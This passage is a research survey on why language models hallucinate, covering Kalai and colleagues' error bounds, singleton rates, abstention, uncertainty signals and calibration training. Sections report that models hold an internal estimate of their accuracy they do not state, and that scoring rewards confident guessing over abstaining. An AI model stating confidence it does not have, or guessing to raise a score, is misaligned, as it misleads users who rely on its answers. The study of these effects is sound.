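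Kalai and colleagues (2026) start from a more general idea, that a model cannot reliably avoid false statements if it cannot tell them from true ones. Their Theorem 1 puts this as an inequality:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The setting is a finite set of plausible texts, which divides into valid texts V and errors E. The training data is a sample from a source that produces only valid texts. The quantities are:

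- err, the error rate, is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the rate at which the model misjudges whether a text is valid (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Half the texts in this test come from the training source, and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise.
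- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ is the miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold 1/|E| and the share of the source's text that does.

The model's probabilities can be used to judge any text, without training the model to do so. The proof compares the errors in these judgments with the errors in the text the model generates.

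A verdict can be wrong because it accepts a false text as valid, which happens when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents each false text with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates the text more than twice as often as the test presents it. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

A verdict is also wrong when it rejects a valid text because the model gives that text a probability at or below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30% of what the source produces, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output, give or take δ, also lies at or below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one in this group has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false, and it adds at least 30% (twice 15%)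 minus |V|/|E| and δ to the model's error rate. Adding the contribution from the other kind of wrong verdict gives the theorem.

The bound is easy to check for a single birthday missing from the training data. If a model gives each date a probability of 1/365, all of them fall just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. The correct date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. δ compares the total probability that the model and the source give to dates above the threshold, and it is zero because there are none. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also the model's actual error rate.

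Suppose the same model always replied "I don't know", which counts as a valid text. It would never be wrong, but it would still reject the right date in the test, so err_iiv would stay at 0.5. All of its output would lie above the threshold, while a source that always gives the date would have no output there. The miscalibration δ would therefore be 1, and the floor would fall below zero. The model can avoid errors without violating the bound because its replies no longer resemble the text it learned from.

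### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

Theorem 1 would be uninformative if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining makes it small. Suppose that 40% of the source's text lies above the threshold but only 30% of the model's output does, so δ is 0.1. We can multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, which is the original model, the slope of the pretraining loss (the average of −log p̂(x)) with respect to s has magnitude δ. Increasing s to about 1.56 raises the model's 30% to 40% and lowers the loss.

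A network whose loss is at a minimum has no such improvement left, so its δ must be close to zero. The network must be flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a mild condition for a large language model. This calibration is also weak because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything.

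OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam fit this account. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's two charts of these results to illustrate their theory, but they note that an exam with four options measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

### The floor for one-off facts

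To get a number out of Theorem 1, one needs to know how often the model misjudges statements. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts in their Theorem 3. Each question in this setting has one right answer, picked at random from a list, and a source either gives that answer or abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

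err ≥ sr − 2 / m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The share of one-off facts in the training data is a good estimate of how often the next example from the same source would contain a fact that the data lacks. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, works because if one training example is removed, the remaining ones lack its fact exactly when that fact occurs once. A model could memorise every one-off birthday and the floor on its error rate would still hold, because its errors would concern people whose birthdays it has never seen.

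The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats a missing answer as if it were drawn at random after training, since the training data contains no information about it. The model's verdicts on such answers are then no better on average than a coin toss, so err_iiv is at least about half the share of missing facts. Because of the factor of 2 in Theorem 1, the model's rate of false statements is at least about the whole share.

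Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, that there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and that the data contains 100 million examples:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 |
| 2 / 364 | 0.0055 |
| (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000) / √100,000,000 | 0.0146 |
| Floor before subtracting δ | 0.1799 |

A calibrated model will therefore give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses, weighting each question by how often it appears in the source. A miscalibration of 0.05 would lower the floor to 13%. With a million training examples the floor is only about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number. The floor is close to the best that a calibrated model can do. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that memorises every answer in the data. When an answer is missing, it abstains at the same rate as the source and otherwise guesses at random. This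 program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate in this example is at most about 20.1%.

Almost every national capital, by contrast, appears many times in any large collection of text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the floor is negative. The theorem then sets no minimum error rate, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. But a negative floor does not guarantee accuracy. Most book and article titles should also appear repeatedly, because authors and journals advertise them, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Something other than missing information must cause them.

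This result is useful in practice, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), because simple counts over the training data can predict a hallucination rate if the model is sufficiently well calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship with controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0% as the share of one-off facts increased. They then deliberately distorted the model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which is the trade-off between calibration and hallucination one would expect from the theorem. They did not test commercial chatbots, whose training data outsiders seldom see.

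### What the bound implies for LeCun's diagnosis

The bound applies to the probabilities a model gives to complete texts, however it computes them. Any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token, and vice versa, so the order of writing makes no statistical difference. Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time. A text-diffusion model that matched the same training text equally well would be subject to the same bound, so changing the decoder alone would not remove it.

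Kalai and Vempala accept that LeCun may be partly right, for computational reasons. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, may not be able to look far enough ahead, so a model may write an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no truthful way to finish. But Kalai and Vempala argue that the training objective doesn't cause this, since predicting every next token and predicting the whole document are the same objective.

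A program that always picks the most likely token, or that uses an energy-based search to find the best complete answer, does not reproduce the training text's frequencies, so the theorem's bound does not apply to it. This does not make it more accurate, because any birthday it gives for a person it has no information about still has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

The architectural view has a better case where the facts are systematic or frequent. The question about the ruler is of this kind, because the laws of mechanics determine the answer, so the theorem gives no reason why a better model should fail on it. Kalai and colleagues treat such failures as the result of poor models. They measure how poor a family of models is by opt, the lowest rate of misjudgement that any member of the family can achieve. For multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one of them right,

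err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for "He lost it and was completely out of" it is "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. With two options and an opt of one half, it must be wrong at least half the time on these prompts, however much text it is trained on.

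Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern case. DeepSeek-V3 failed every time, but Kalai and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted letters reliably. R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought, which turned the tokens into single letters. They take this as evidence that V3 is a poor model for the task, assuming that the two learned from similar data. R1 also writes one token at a time, so counting reliably required room for intermediate steps but not a different method of generation.

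Limited memory may explain the invented references. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a system that has to score statements as facts or non-facts but has too little space to store all the facts. They compare it to a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that sometimes accepts items that aren't in it. They prove that even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient use of limited space is to give high confidence to some non-facts rather than to abstain or forget. Their experiments on synthetic and real data support this result. This fits LeCun's general claim that the design is partly at fault, but the fault is limited storage, which a database of titles would correct, and has nothing to do with world models or token order.

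### What the bound implies for Bengio's diagnosis

The theorems support Bengio's central claim that the training target causes confident falsehoods, but they also show that his account of the target is incomplete. In Kalai and colleagues' setting, every assertion in the data is true, so "somebody wrote X" always implies "X is true", and separating communication acts from facts would not help. The model still hallucinates because it makes specific statements as readily as its sources did, without having the information they had.

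Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not stop a calibrated model from making false statements, because the model learns to abstain as often as the writers of its training text do, whether or not it has the answer. Suppose those writers give a date in 90% of cases and say "I don't know" in the other 10%. For a person missing from its data, the model will also say "I don't know" 10% of the time and invent a date the other 90%. The writers said "I don't know" when they lacked the information, but the model cannot copy this because it lacks the information in different cases.

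The bound does not apply to the Predictor, because it reports a probability for a claim and does not generate claims in proportion to their frequency. But the bound would apply again if someone sampled text from the Predictor's next-word probabilities. The benefit depends as much on how the developer uses the probabilities as on how the system learned them.

Guo and Li's result is more of a problem for Bengio, because his Predictor scores statements. A network too small to store every fact might give some falsehoods high scores. Its scores could still be calibrated about claims, since one in ten statements scored at 90% can be false, but a user who saw only one of those statements would not know whether it was true.

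A system can also avoid false statements by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Because this program never hallucinates, they argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have been through pretraining alone. A finished chatbot that rarely hallucinated would have to be poorly calibrated to its training text. Post-training can cause this, but whether it does depends largely on how developers score abstentions.

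### Statements that the training data does not contain

The theorems leave open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration while still saying new things. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026), a preprint from May, addresses this question within Kalai and Vempala's framework. It defines a model's innovation rate as the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. Its main result is that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. The converse also holds, because the training data in this framework contains only true statements, so a model must innovate to hallucinate.

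The proof assumes that true statements are rare, with at most K in total, and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Each statement in the set U of unseen statements is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If there are at least 1,000 unseen falsehoods for every true statement, K/|U| is at most 0.001. Das and Srivastava's bound then implies, with 95% probability, that at least 98% of what the model says outside its training data is false. If 30% of its output is new, at least 29.4% of its output is false.

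Changing how a model chooses among unseen statements does not reduce hallucination. Nearly all such statements are false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them gives most of it to falsehoods. If it instead puts all its probability on one, it will almost certainly pick a false one, because it has no information to choose by. Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination only if the model also makes fewer unsupported statements, for example by abstaining.

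The second assumption limits the result to arbitrary facts. A sum that nobody has ever written down is an unseen statement, but a model that has learned arithmetic can work out whether it is true. A model that never innovated could do little more than repeat its training sentences. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

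In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, and measured how often the output was new. Human judges and four language models then decided whether each output could pass as a review. The two rates rose together for every judge. But an output can pass as a review without being true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

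### A proof that covers every computer program

A different kind of result seems to make hallucination inevitable for all models, calibrated or not. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) adapts diagonalisation, the argument that Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. Imagine a table with a row for every possible model and a column for every question, and for simplicity let every answer be yes or no:

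| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Truth, by construction | no | yes | no |

The last row gives the opposite of Model 1's answer to question 1, the opposite of Model 2's answer to question 2, and so on down the diagonal. If these are the true answers, every model in the table is wrong about at least one question. The table has a row for every stage of every model's training, so further training only moves a model to another row that also contains an error. The paper then shows that each model errs on infinitely many questions, and extends the argument to all language models that a computer can run.

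This does not show that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes. There are also infinitely many multiples of a trillion, yet a person could go a lifetime without meeting one. The proof counts questions without considering how often people ask them, and it constructs the true answers specifically to defeat the models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states the reply in its title. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is more informative here because it gives a rate.

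The proof also shows only that no model answers every question correctly. When a model answers "I don't know", as the program with the database and the calculator does, it counts as wrong under the diagonal argument, but it has not hallucinated. The same distinction applies to problems that are solvable in principle but too hard in practice, such as Kalai and colleagues' example of decrypting a message without the key. No computer can break a good cipher in reasonable time, so a model that imitates text containing decrypted messages will produce false ones, but a model that can decline to answer need not.

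The diagonal argument favours neither diagnosis, because it does not depend on anything LeCun and Bengio disagree about. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it holds whatever the architecture, learning algorithm, prompt or training data. A planner built on a JEPA would be wrong about some questions if it had to answer all of them, and so would a Predictor that had to answer yes or no. The survey also calls outside help, such as document retrieval, indispensable. Retrieval may well reduce errors, but the proof gives no special reason to expect this, because a language model connected to a searchable database is still a computer program and has its own row in the table.

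## Whether models know when they are uncertain, and why they do not say so

A chatbot can keep its rate of false statements below the theorems' lower bound by abstaining, but it needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong to decide when to abstain. If language models lack such a sign, developers would have to build one, as Bengio proposes with the Predictor. If models have one but don't report it, changing how developers score and reward answers might be enough to make them abstain when they should.

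Researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty in a model's token probabilities, its internal activity, the confidence it states when asked, and whether it declines to answer. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. A model could contain a good estimate of its accuracy and still state 95% confidence in every answer, or state low confidence and answer anyway.

Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the confidence scores rank the answers, so a signal that gave every right answer 95% and every wrong answer 90% would have a perfect AUROC and very poor calibration.

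### Early evidence, and the effect of post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true, and took the probability of the reply "True" as the model's confidence. For large models, this confidence was fairly well calibrated on many kinds of question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were poorly calibrated there.

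OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training. It measured this on a multiple-choice exam. Exams are a special case because text that pairs exam questions with answers usually gives the correct letter, so a model that predicts the letter well also assigns a sensible probability to the option being true. In a biography, by contrast, a low probability for the next word may mean only that the sentence could be phrased in several ways.

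Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a 2025 talk, cited the GPT-4 result as a sign that post-training reduces hallucination and calibration together. The theorems imply this for calibration to the text. On an exam where the model must choose an option, however, losing calibration does not reduce hallucination and only makes the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answer is right.

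Post-training doesn't remove all of a model's information about whether its answers are right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, gave multiple-choice questions to four post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4. He then adjusted their token probabilities using a separate set of questions. The adjusted probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80.

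The signal is weaker in longer text. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trained a small network to recognise false or illogical responses from the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. It reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for response length alone. But the probabilities came from running Llama 3.1 over responses from existing collections, not responses it had written itself. The result shows that false text tends to have a different pattern of probabilities, but it is only indirect evidence that a model could detect its own errors.

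### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model's probabilities for single tokens mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, separated the two by asking the same question several times and grouping together answers that imply each other. If a share p₁ of the answers has one meaning, p₂ another and so on, the semantic entropy is

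H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

DeepSeek-V3's three different guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday have a semantic entropy of log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" have a semantic entropy of zero because they mean the same thing. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of about 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for the same calculation without grouping answers by meaning.

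Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as an invented birthday, and it detects these easily. If a model said every time that we use only ten per cent of our brains, the entropy would be zero and the method would miss the error.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) found a similar blind spot in a program that used a single score to decide which answers to block. The score combined how much three attempts disagreed, how much rephrasing the question changed the answer, and how little the answer overlapped with the supplied documents. On ten questions whose documents contradicted each other, GPT-4o still answered seven when it should have abstained. It had picked one document and stuck to it, so its answers looked stable and well supported.

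### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found part of a mechanism for abstaining in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced "features", patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. When the question names somebody familiar, other features suppress them, and the model answers.

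The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. When the researchers activated the features for known names, or suppressed those for unknown ones, the model named a sport for Batkin. This is evidence that the features help cause the refusal rather than merely accompany it.

The same mechanism can misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model did not have the specific fact. A model could similarly invent a birthplace for the nineteenth-century engineer if it has seen her name often enough to recognise it but has never seen where she was born. The experiment covers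 one model and a few prompts, so it shows that this kind of failure exists but not how often it occurs.

### Whether the internal signal tracks truth

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) makes the best case that models have an estimate of their own accuracy that they don't report. Miao and Ungar asked each question 50 times to measure how often a model got it right, then trained a probe on the network's internal activity to predict that rate. For a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, even though the prompt did not mention confidence.

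A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated in words and explained 85% of its variation. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the network's activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has an estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Perpendicular directions alone don't establish this, because activity along them can still rise and fall together.

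Their intervention is more convincing. They pushed the network's activity along the direction for stated confidence until that confidence matched the probe's estimate of accuracy, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The network therefore contained usable information about its own accuracy. However, the researchers had to train the probe on questions whose answers they could check, so somebody outside the model had to work out which activity goes with being right.

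Without any intervention, the pretrained Llama 3.1 model stated an average confidence of between 19% and 52% in different tests, while its post-trained version stated about 88%. Directions taken from the pretrained models also shifted the confidence that the post-trained models stated. This suggests that the mechanism for stating confidence partly survives post-training, but it doesn't show that the estimate of accuracy does.

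Other evidence suggests that models contain facts they fail to state. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model's internal activity often identified more correct facts than its answers did. In some cases the activity ranked the right answer highest, but the model consistently failed to write it. The paper also notes that correctness is harder to read from internal activity in mathematics than in trivia.

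A probe that separates right from wrong answers does not necessarily measure truth. In *Not One Belief*, a single-author preprint, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers and applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. If the probe measured truth, its score should not rise when the model repeats a mistake. In a Qwen2.5 model, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions that the model answered wrongly twice. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model was settling on.

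That result held on new questions for this one Qwen model and had some support from a Llama model, but it did not hold on new questions for four others. Tran also compared the probe with stated confidence, with the likelihood of the answer's tokens and with Kadavath and colleagues' "True" test, and the four measures often moved in different directions within the same conversation. There may be no single quantity that can be called the model's confidence.

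*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues more generally that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. Recall is usually a good sign of truth, but it would not be for a falsehood that the model has seen many times. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that researchers have found inside pretrained models as consistency with most of the examples in the training data. If that is right, the signal would be good at detecting an invented birthday but poor at detecting a misconception that more pages repeat than correct.

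Models can also have the necessary facts and use them badly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In their illustrative example, the two are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein, because his name and "special relativity" so often occur together.

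Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate on 2,925 such questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models still made many errors when they had answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. A test of whether a model has the facts would miss these errors. Catching them would require a signal about how the model reasoned from those facts.

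### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran's experiment compared all three kinds of evidence on the same questions. A model first chose an answer and, in a separate step, rated its confidence in it. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this decision when it rated its confidence.

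Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness. When the models chose their confidence from a scale of labelled levels, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.53 and 0.65, in most cases well below that of the token probabilities. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC up to 0.26 higher than for correctness. Token probabilities were not consistently better at predicting this than at predicting correctness. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark, so its numerical ratings there carried almost no information.

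Kumaran reads stated confidence as a measure of how ready the model is to commit to an answer, rather than as a noisy estimate of correctness that leads the model to abstain when it falls below some threshold. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's later decision to answer or abstain, but it barely predicted whether the answer was correct. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

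A model's confidence in its answer seems to form before anyone asks about it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering a network's activity at a position close to the answer raised or lowered the confidence it later stated, while altering it at control positions had no effect. The stated confidence may still be only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

The models' decisions to abstain were only weakly related to whether their answers were correct. In Kumaran's tests, the non-reasoning models abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one in every case, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The overall abstention rate varied far more, from 6% to 83% depending on the model and benchmark, so part of what looks like caution is a general tendency to abstain.

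When the Qwen model in Tran's work was allowed to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, which would have prevented nearly all of those hallucinations. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had twice answered correctly. Simply asking again corrected two of 81 persistent errors, and starting a new conversation corrected none.

Instructions to abstain can work better when the prompt contains the relevant evidence. In Hintsanen's test of 50 questions with supplied documents, telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the rate of wrong or unsupported answers from 30% to zero, though the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. The test was small and covered only three older OpenAI models, but it shows that at least some models can abstain sensibly when asked, so it is reasonable to ask why they don't do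 so by default.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday then earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

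A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose an answer is right with probability q, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × L

which is positive only when q is greater than L / (1 + L). For a guess that is 60% likely to be right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Confidence needed before guessing pays |
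|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | any above 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | above 50% |
| 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | above 75% |

The same person with the same information should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a person should answer only when more than 75% sure, just as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

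Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6. OpenAI's o4-mini also scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini for plain accuracy on one test of factual questions, although o4-mini makes far more errors.

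Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy looks like a step backwards. This is plausible, but they do not show experimentally that changing the benchmarks changes the models that companies release. Bengio's account of post-training suggests that ratings by people who cannot check an answer would also discourage models from expressing uncertainty.

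A model may not need to be powerful to know when to abstain. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration needs much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident it is in its answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because they measured what the models of 2022 had learned, not the minimum computing power that calibration requires.

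### The open-rubric experiment

An open rubric is a scoring rule for right answers, errors and abstentions that the test-taker sees in advance. Teachers often share one before an exam, but benchmarks that penalise errors have usually done so without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they did the research.

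They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their example of a method that reduces hallucination was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Like semantic entropy, the check uses disagreement between answers to measure uncertainty.

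The researchers first asked the questions without stating a scoring rule. They then repeated the test, telling the model that abstaining would earn half credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The wrong-answer rates in the table are calculated from the published scores with and without the penalty.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the check | Wrong answers, without → with | Score under an open rubric with penalty 1, without → with |
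|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones for every 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see it fall from 0.49 to 0.42 and reject the check. Under the open rubric with a penalty of 1, the same check raises the score from 0.18 to 0.30. In all four models, accuracy falls and the open-rubric score rises, though the amounts vary.

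Much of that reversal comes from applying the penalty rather than stating it. When a penalty of 1 was applied but not stated in the prompt, the check also raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule in the prompt also raised GPT-5's score without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18. The model evidently had some ability to hold back its worse guesses but used it only when the prompt stated the penalty for errors.

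When there was no penalty, the open rubric's instruction was always to give a best guess, and the check slightly improved accuracy for all four models, from 0.50 to 0.51 in GPT-5's case. The method differed slightly here because the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. They add that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess", so a test of this kind may count some honest replies as errors.

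### Training models to report or act on confidence

Developers can put the same incentives into post-training. One method has the model give an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1, and rewards it with 2c − c² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

2qc − c²

which is highest when c equals q. A model that is 60% likely to be right gets an expected reward of 0.36 for saying 60%, 0.20 for claiming certainty and zero for claiming no confidence at all. Damani and colleagues introduced a reward of this form under the name RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

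Another approach includes abstention in the training reward, giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for an error. TruthRL sets the penalty at one point, which should produce a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. But a hospital and a pub quiz need different thresholds, and with a fixed penalty each needs a separately trained model.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model behaved the same whether the prompt specified 10% or 90% accuracy. He and colleagues trace this failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. To compare several responses to the same question, the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, then divides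 by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose half the responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions, which score 0. A wrong answer loses 1 point with a target of 50% and 9 points with a target of 90%. Subtracting the mean reward leaves wrong answers at −0.5 and −4.5. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so dividing by them gives −1 in both cases, which removes the only difference between the two targets. When all the responses get the same reward, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

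He and colleagues left out the division. This made penalties for high targets large enough to destabilize training, so they gradually scaled down all rewards for those targets during training. Scaling the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention by the same factor doesn't change the best decision.

When the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10, but right answers also fell, from roughly 55 to 41.

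When told to answer every question, the trained models did almost as well as models trained only to answer correctly, so the method did not noticeably reduce their general ability. The larger version, with 30 billion total parameters, came close to its targets in mathematics and science.

The result on SimpleQA was much worse. The larger model could answer only about 8% of a checked version of the questions. Across ten accuracy targets, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short by an average of 37 percentage points, about as much as a model that answered everything would have. The training reduced errors by making the model abstain more, but it hardly helped the model recognise the few answers it had right. RLCR's confidence scores did no better.

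The difference between subjects fits the division between systematic and arbitrary facts. In mathematics, a model can often tell that a solution is wrong by checking its own working. An obscure date involves no working to check, so the model has to rely on how familiar the date is from training. A model that knows so few of the answers should abstain on nearly every question, but the trained model still scored worse than one that always declined.

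Training of this kind can also fail completely if the model learns to abstain every time, because its responses and rewards would then be identical and the algorithm would have nothing to compare. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) names this danger in its title.

### What Bengio would still find missing

These methods partly implement Bengio's remedy without changing the architecture. Like the objective he wants, the RLCR reward is highest for an accurate probability and does not depend on anyone's approval. Training this way rewards a chatbot for reporting when it is unsure, which neither pretraining nor most post-training does.

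The reward depends on having an answer that someone can check. He et al. trained on mathematics problems and factual questions with known answers, and their poor results on SimpleQA show that calibration learned from those questions does not automatically extend to rarer facts. For a disputed medical claim or a historical event with conflicting accounts, there may be no known answer to train on. Bengio's design is meant to learn about such claims without known answers.

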